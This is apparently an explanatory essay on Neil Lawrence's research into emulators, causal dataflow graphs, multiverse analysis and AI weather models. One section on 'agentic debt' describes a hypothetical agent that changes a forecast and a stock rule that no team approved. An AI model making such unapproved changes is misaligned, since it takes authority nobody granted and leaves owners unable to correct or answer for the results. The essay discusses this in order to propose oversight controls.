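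In the 2019 seminar, Lawrence uses a taxi app to show how emulation would fit in. The app has two seconds to assign a driver but only 50 milliseconds to quote a price, which depends on that assignment. Lawrence would have engineers declare the missing assignment as a "hypothetical stream", which a fast model then estimates, ideally with an error bar. The real assignment arrives soon afterwards, so software could keep checking the model against it and retrain the model when necessary. Amazon had already released Milan, a programming language for data streams, but the seminar presents hypothetical streams as a design and gives no results from a live service.

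Paleyes, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Dataflow graphs as complete causal graphs*, come closest to the question that deep emulation is meant to answer. They imagine a coffee retailer whose data scientist has a more accurate demand forecast but worries that other services have adapted to the old one. She could use logged data to estimate how each component's output depends on its inputs, substitute the new forecasts, and calculate the effects downstream. This works only if she knows all the connections between components, which a dataflow design records automatically. The record covers only the software, so it would miss the link between two inputs if a storm both delayed deliveries and changed demand.

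The coffee retailer is fictional. The experiments test a different use of the same graph, which is to find the cause of a change that has already happened. *Causal fault localisation in dataflow systems* (Paleyes and Lawrence, 2023) extended these experiments to five demonstrations on three software frameworks. In one, they introduced a bug that made an insurance program classify every low-value claim as simple. In another, they slowed down one component of an earthquake dashboard. They ran each demonstration 20 times, and the altered component or input had the highest average score in all five.

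The scores are less informative about uncertainty. In one run of the insurance test, the output of the faulty component received a "probability" of 50%. The figures in this table are the sizes of the scores, rescaled to add up to one. Paleyes and Lawrence suggest that developers could use them to judge how confident the method is, but nobody tested whether a component with a score of 50% is at fault half the time, so the figures are not the calibrated uncertainty an emulator needs. The graphs also had at most 20 nodes and no loops, while modern software can have thousands of nodes. Paleyes and Lawrence say the method is not ready for production.

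### The multiverse study

The group has also used Emukit to test machine learning research findings, rather than deployed systems. In *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022) asked whether published claims hold up under reasonable changes to an experiment. They used multiverse analysis, a method from psychology in which researchers repeat a study under every combination of defensible choices. Training a neural network for every combination would take too much computation, so they fitted a Gaussian process to results from a sample of them. They used Emukit to choose each new batch by integrated variance reduction, which suits learning about the whole range of choices.

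Their first case was a dispute over two methods for training neural networks. Earlier researchers had reported that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum beats Adam, a popular method that adapts its step sizes. Others had found that the advantage disappears after tuning epsilon, a small constant in Adam that most people ignore. Bell and colleagues compared the methods on one image dataset, in three batches of 32 settings that varied epsilon and the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. SGD did better over a wide middle range of learning rates, and Adam at the extremes. The learning rate explained about 99% of the variation and epsilon almost none.

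Both methods used the same learning rate in this comparison, although they often work best at different ones. The comparison therefore shows that which method does better depends on the learning rate, but not which is better when each uses its best learning rate. Bell and colleagues suggest that the choice of method may make little difference once the learning rate is right.

The second case was about batch size, the number of examples a network processes before each update. Several studies had found that networks trained with large batches do worse on new data. Bell and colleagues varied the learning rate and the batch size, from 16 to 8,192, using three network designs and three image datasets. Of 224 training runs, 9 failed to converge and 115 did not reach 99% accuracy on their training data, so the main analysis used the other 100. Of these, 22 were on Tiny ImageNet, where no network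 got more than 1% of the test images right.

On the other two datasets, accuracy held up with large batches as long as the learning rate rose too. Bell and colleagues concluded that, after accounting for the learning rate, there was no consistent evidence that large batches reduce accuracy. The contour plots support this, but the formal test supports it only weakly. A model in which batch size and learning rate interact explained the data only 1.7 times as well as one without the interaction, or 2.9 times as well when Tiny ImageNet was excluded. Statisticians usually regard ratios below about 3 as barely worth mentioning. The result also leaves out every setting that failed to fit its training data.

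The project used 1,138 hours of GPU time and cost about $775. It trained each configuration only once and assumed that random variation was the same across configurations. The network designs were already old in 2022, so the study is now more useful as an example of the method than as advice on training.

Multiverse analysis has since spread, often without emulators. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) reports 3,072 versions of one study, only six of which matched the original on all four outcomes. When each analysis is quick, researchers can run them all. AI can also do much of the work. In *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026), a coding agent ran 480 versions of a brain-imaging analysis, showing that one result depended on the choice of statistical method.

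Researchers who run more versions still have to decide which ones belong in the analysis. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) cites a criticism that one multiverse study included mostly inferior combinations, which made its findings look more uncertain than they were. The same concern applies to Adam's wins at extreme learning rates, if few researchers would choose those settings. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that too many alternatives, or poorly justified ones, can hide real effects.

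### AI agents and agentic debt

In *AI for Science*, slides for a March 2026 workshop, Lawrence and Lillicrap argue that AI agents could reduce both technical and intellectual debt. In the buying system, for example, an agent could read every team's code and trace why an order had changed. Agents might also write the emulators that nobody has time to build by hand, though someone would still have to check the uncertainty of each one.

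Lawrence and Lillicrap warn that agents can also create "agentic debt", meaning delegation without clear authority or authorship. Suppose a manager asks an agent to reduce shortages, and it changes both the forecast and the stock rule. The agent may be able to explain both changes, in which case there is no intellectual debt. But if neither team approved them, it is unclear who had the right to make them or who is responsible if the warehouse fills up. Much of an organisation's judgement about when to object or stop is unwritten, so an agent may never see it.

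*Intellectual Debt in the Agent Era*, a set of slides from Lawrence's group, recommends that every agent have an owner, a record of its actions and approvals, and limits on what it can affect. It also recommends that agents pause and refer a decision to someone else when unsure. This is similar to Lawrence's rule for emulators and has the same weakness, since an overconfident agent won't pause. The slides don't measure how common agentic debt is or test whether these controls reduce it.

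Lawrence has a commercial interest in this argument. In 2025 he co-founded Trent AI, a London security company, and he is its chief scientist. The company launched in April 2026 with $13 million in seed funding, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI agent security startup Trent AI launches with $13M in funding* (2026). Its product uses AI agents to find security problems in other agents and their code, rank them and suggest fixes. In March 2026, he gave a talk to the company, *Agentic Security at Trent* (2026), about how organisations can keep their judgement while delegating more work to agents. He was concerned about systems that nobody can explain several years before Trent AI was founded, but he was already building the company when he presented the case for agentic debt.

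## Emulators and uncertainty in science

Lawrence wants scientists to combine learned models with mechanistic models built from known laws, and to state the conditions under which a learned model is reliable. In their March 2026 slides, Lawrence and Lillicrap list hybrid simulation with "explicit validity regimes" as a technical priority for scientific AI. They don't explain how to set the limits of such a regime.

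*AI for Science: An Emerging Agenda* (Berens, Cranmer and colleagues, 2023), which Lawrence wrote with four colleagues after a seminar in September 2022, considers how a landscape will respond to a changing climate. Physicists have good equations for evaporation, but plants open and close their pores differently in extreme heat, and a model fitted to past conditions may not capture that. A hybrid model keeps the known equations and learns the rest from data. Lawrence and his colleagues expect such a model to be easier to interpret and more reliable. But the equations constrain only part of the model, so it could account for all the water and still be wrong about how much the plants release.

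### Building and checking simulations

The agenda recommends emulators, together with Bayesian methods for planning the runs, as one way to make simulation more efficient. It also describes a case where emulation didn't help much. Researchers emulated ice sheets, or parts of them, to make the models run faster. The method worked, but it wasn't clear that glaciologists needed it.

Berens and colleagues suggest checking a simulation by comparing the spread of its outputs with the spread of real observations. They think an overconfident model usually does more harm in science than an overly cautious one, because it can produce misleading results and send research in unproductive directions. Rivera also preferred caution, accepting intervals that were sometimes too wide.

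Some checks depend on subject experts, who may not be able to list every assumption in advance but will notice when an output looks wrong. The agenda therefore treats modelling as a cycle of building, computing, criticising and rebuilding.

In the 2026 slides, Lawrence and Lillicrap leave open how far scientists can trust emulators. One of the workshop questions is whether researchers are converging on a standard recipe that pairs slow, accurate simulators with fast surrogates, and how they would know when the surrogates "truly generalize".

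### An epidemic on a laptop

Gessner, González and Mahsereci (2019), in *Active Multi-Information Source Bayesian Quadrature*, simulated a disease spreading through 100 people, one of whom was infected at the start. They assumed that they knew the recovery rate but not the infection rate, $a$. They wanted the expected size of the peak, averaged over the plausible infection rates:

$$\int h(a)\,p(a)\,da.$$

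Here $h(a)$ is the average number of people infected at the peak when the infection rate is $a$, and $p(a)$ is the probability density of that rate. A second integral gives the expected time of the peak.

Chance matters in such a small population, so Paleyes and colleagues had to average many random epidemics to find $h(a)$ for a single infection rate, which took about 16 seconds on a laptop. They report that computing a reference value for each integral took about an hour, enough time to try roughly 225 infection rates. Emukit's Bayesian quadrature loop, which selects the rates to try, finished in a few minutes. It estimated the expected peak at 62 ± 5 people and its expected time at 1.05 ± 0.1 time units.

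The ± 5 is the uncertainty about the average that remains after a small number of runs. Individual epidemics could vary much more. The averages also leave out epidemics that died out before the first patient infected anyone. The assumed disease is extremely contagious. If nobody else were immune, the first patient would infect about 21 people on average, which is more than the usual estimates for measles.

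Gessner and colleagues then added a second simulator, a set of differential equations that ignores chance and the incubation period. It ran about 2,000 times faster than the first but gave a biased answer on its own. With both simulators, their method needed one more run of the slow one to reach a good estimate of the peak's size, compared with six more for ordinary Bayesian quadrature. Five runs of the slow simulator take 80 seconds, so the result matters mainly for simulators that take hours.

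The stated uncertainty was too low at first because the researchers set the scale from an initial run that used an unlikely infection rate. More runs corrected this, but someone who had stopped early would have had a poor estimate with a narrow interval.

Even a perfect estimate of the integral would describe only this simulator. Lawrence and Lillicrap illustrate where science needs judgement by asking whether a Covid-19 model accounts for face masks and hotel closures. The simulator here includes neither, and its emulator's error bars would not reveal the omission.

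### Reusing simulations of nuclear collisions

Physicists collide heavy nuclei to create quark–gluon plasma, a state of matter that filled the universe microseconds after the Big Bang. The plasma lasts about $10^{-23}$ seconds, so physicists study it by adjusting a simulator's parameters until its output fits the particles they detect. This can require millions of evaluations, and each parameter setting takes about 1,000 hours of processor time. Gaussian process emulators are standard in this field because they need only hundreds of settings and give an uncertainty for each prediction.

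Each type of collision normally needs its own emulator. Liyanage, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient emulation of relativistic heavy ion collisions with transfer learning*, tried to reduce the number of simulator runs by adapting an emulator of lead collisions to gold collisions at a much lower energy. They used Emukit and the multi-fidelity formula, with the lead simulator in place of the rough one, so the gold emulator had to learn only a scaling factor and the remaining difference.

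The simulator had 17 parameters. For each type of collision, Liyanage and colleagues had results from 473 training settings and 100 separate test settings. They measured accuracy by the mean squared difference between the emulator's predictions and the simulator's outputs on the test settings, after putting the outputs on a common scale.

With 47 gold settings, the adapted emulator had about half the mean squared error of an ordinary one. It needed half as many gold settings to come within 10% of the accuracy that the ordinary emulator reached with all 473. The savings were larger when the collisions still involved lead and only the simulator's method of turning cooling plasma into particles changed. For one such change, 35 settings were enough, and processor time fell more than tenfold.

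These savings assume that the lead simulations have already been run. They also exclude the test runs, which would add about 100,000 processor hours for each emulator. The 35 training settings took about 28,000 hours in the most successful case, so testing took more than three times as long as training. Liyanage and colleagues suggest avoiding most of the extra processor time by holding back different parts of the training data in turn for testing.

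Mean squared error also measures only the accuracy of the emulator's predictions. When physicists fit the simulator to real data, they add the emulator's variance to the other uncertainties. If that variance is too small, they may rule out plausible parameter values, even if the emulator's average error is low.

### Neural networks and record-breaking weather

Large neural networks are the main challenge to Lawrence's Gaussian process approach. GraphCast and similar models learn from decades of data to forecast global weather. Their usual training set, ERA5, combines past observations with a physical model to reconstruct the atmosphere, so a network trained on it is partly an emulator of that physical model and partly a model of the weather. It can produce a forecast in minutes on one GPU, while a conventional forecast needs a supercomputer. Most of these networks still depend on a physical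 model for their starting conditions, but the first networks that work directly from observations have appeared.

Neural networks now often beat physical weather models on average accuracy. Their accuracy on extremes, where one might expect a learned model to fail, is disputed. Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared GraphCast and two other networks with the main physical model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The networks underestimated how often records were broken and by how much, and their errors were larger when a record was broken by a wider margin. Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI weather models have a structural problem with unprecedented conditions.

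Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that the comparison was unfair. Those networks give a single forecast, and their training rewards them for predicting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36, 38, 40, 42 or 44°C, and the record is 41°C. The average is 40°C, so a network that forecast the average perfectly would not predict a record, although the chance of one is 40%. A single run of a physical model gives one of the possible outcomes, so it will sometimes exceed the record.

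A fairer test is to have each system give a probability. The Brier score is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the record falls and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. In the example, a forecast of 40% would score 0.24 on average, the lowest of any probability, while a forecast of no record would score 0.40.

Wessel and colleagues used scores of this kind to compare two neural networks with ECMWF's physical ensemble, a set of runs started from slightly different conditions. The networks, WeatherGen (a version of GenCast) and WeatherNext 2, also produce many possible forecasts. The test covered temperatures over land in 2022. The table includes a version of the physical ensemble with a standard statistical correction. The first two columns are for forecasts three days ahead.

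| Forecast | Better overall score than physical ensemble | Better Brier score for records | Records above every forecast in the ensemble | Observed records for each one forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical ensemble | – | – | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| Physical ensemble, corrected | 14% | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 17% | 21% | 11–21% | 0.94–0.96 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 25% | 24% | 9–17% | 0.97 |

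The last column should ideally be 1. The physical ensemble gave records too little probability and the corrected version gave them too much, while both networks were close to 1. The corrected ensemble is a simple hybrid of the kind Lawrence favours. It did much better than the physical ensemble and missed about as few records as the networks, but its probabilities were worse than theirs.

These "records" are specific to a place, a month and a time of day, so a record for London in January might be an ordinary temperature for London in June. The training data of a global network may include many examples of similar conditions. Wessel and colleagues also defined records relative to the years 1979 to 2017. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond the record* that the WeatherNext 2 forecasts available for 2022 come from a version trained on data up to 2021. If Wessel and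 colleagues used that version, its training data may have included temperatures above some of those records.

Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this problem by using records up to 2021. They compared four AI ensembles with the physical one at lead times of two to ten days. The AI models did better on hot and cold records at almost every lead time, and for heat their advantage grew as the records became more extreme. This was partly because the physical ensemble predicted extreme heat records too often. For wind, the advantage shrank with more extreme records and longer lead times.

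Wessel and colleagues also found that the choice of reference data can reverse the ranking of single-forecast models. Neither ERA5 nor ECMWF's own analysis is a direct measurement, and a model may score better against the one it was trained on. They also checked their results against weather station measurements, which confirmed them.

*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) offers some support even for the single-forecast networks. Its method measures how much information a forecast contains about extremes once statisticians have converted it into probabilities. GraphCast and another network, FuXi, were the most informative in most settings, including for record-breaking events. The method measures potential, since a user would still have to convert the forecasts into probabilities.

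Together, these studies are strong evidence against the claim that neural networks generally fail on local heat records. But the two ensemble studies cover the same year, so they can't show how the networks would perform in a substantially different climate.

### Choosing between the two kinds of emulator

The collision and weather problems differ in almost every way that matters for the choice of method. The physicists had 473 computationally demanding runs, 17 inputs and a few outputs of interest. Weather forecasters have decades of data and want to predict the whole atmosphere from its current state. An exact Gaussian process has to invert a matrix with one row per run. Doubling the number of runs multiplies that work by about eight, so the calculation is easy with 473 runs but impractical with millions.

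A Gaussian process is therefore usually the better first choice for a new simulator with tens or hundreds of slow runs and a modest number of inputs, especially if researchers will use its uncertainty to choose the next run. A neural network makes more sense when a large archive of runs already exists, the output is complex and many people will reuse the model, because the effort of training then matters less. Some cases in physics fall in between, because researchers can generate large training sets by solving known equations. Lawrence and Lillicrap see networks trained on such data as a promising way to study what AI models learn and when they generalise, since the right answers are clearer.

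The weather results weaken one argument for Gaussian processes, that they provide uncertainty estimates and neural networks don't. *How AI is Changing the Practice of Science* (2025), an article from ai@cam, a University of Cambridge AI programme, argues that larger models do not make uncertainty easier to quantify. It has no byline, so it isn't a statement by Lawrence. WeatherNext 2 gives well-calibrated probabilities for heat, but size alone doesn't explain this. Its developers trained it on a score that rewards accurate probabilities, and forecasters can check its predictions against new observations every day, which few scientific simulators allow.

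### Failure outside the training data

Any emulator can fail far from its training data. The uncertainty of a Gaussian process with a standard kernel grows there, but only up to a limit. In the earlier example with one run at $x=0$, the emulator predicts about 0 with a standard deviation of 1 at $x=3$. If the simulator changes abruptly before that point and returns 10, the error is ten standard deviations. The emulator's uncertainty does increase away from the data, but far too little to account for this error. A neural network's uncertainty may not increase at all, because nothing guarantees that its forecasts will spread out in unfamiliar conditions.

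Lawrence's rule of running the simulator where the emulator's predictions are uncertain improves the emulator in those regions, but it misses regions where the predictions are wrong and the estimated uncertainty is low. More runs also can't correct the simulator's own errors, since they only make the emulator reproduce those errors more accurately.

Comparison with real observations can expose those errors, but a network trained on a mixture of observations and simulation may have the same errors. Wessel and colleagues found that the physical ensemble's probabilities for extreme heat were much better calibrated by day than by night, when physical models are less accurate for the air near the ground. The networks showed a weaker form of the same pattern, which may have come from their training data. Observations also cover only conditions that have already occurred. A model can fit past observations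 because two of its errors cancel out, then fail when new conditions change one of them.

Physical laws provide another check. ai@cam suggests that a weather forecast is probably unreliable if it violates the conservation of energy. This check would catch some bad forecasts, but a forecast can conserve energy and still put a storm in the wrong place.

Stated limits of validity tell people when not to use an emulator, but they are hard to write when there are many inputs. In the collision study, setting each of the 17 parameters to its lowest or highest value gives 131,072 combinations, and the 473 training settings could cover fewer than 0.4% of them. A new setting can therefore be within the range for every parameter and still be far from every run. Useful limits would have to describe combinations of inputs as well as the range of each one. They still wouldn't cover a factor nobody thought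 to include, such as face masks in the epidemic simulator.

### Prediction and explanation

Lawrence and Lillicrap distinguish three aims of science: prediction, explanation and control. They list GraphCast as an example of prediction. They argue that machine learning is good at finding patterns, but that scientists also need to know why something happens and what an intervention would change. They ask when prediction is enough but give no general answer.

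An accurate prediction is often enough for a heat warning. A city needs to know the chance of dangerous heat, and it can check past forecasts without understanding how a neural network produced them. ai@cam describes a model that uses routine cognitive tests to predict the progression of Alzheimer's disease more accurately than expensive brain imaging. The model could help a doctor decide which patients to monitor closely, but it wouldn't show how to treat them, since practising the tests might raise a patient's score without slowing the disease.

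The collision study complicates the distinction, because its emulators helped with explanation too. Liyanage and colleagues used them to calculate how much each group of parameters affected the results. For a group $X_j$ and an output $Y$, the measure is

$$S_j = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j]\right)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)},$$

the share of the output's variance that comes from that group alone. In head-on lead collisions, the average sideways momentum of particles called pions depended most on the plasma's bulk viscosity, its resistance to changes in volume. They also applied the measure to the difference between the lead and gold simulators, to find out which parts of the physics made the two diverge.

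This was possible because the emulator's inputs were physical quantities that the researchers could vary one group at a time. Whether a learned model can help explain something therefore depends partly on its inputs, not only on whether it contains equations. The explanation is still about the simulator. Liyanage and colleagues used three versions of the simulation stage in which plasma turns into particles, each with different physical assumptions, and physicists need collider data to decide between them.
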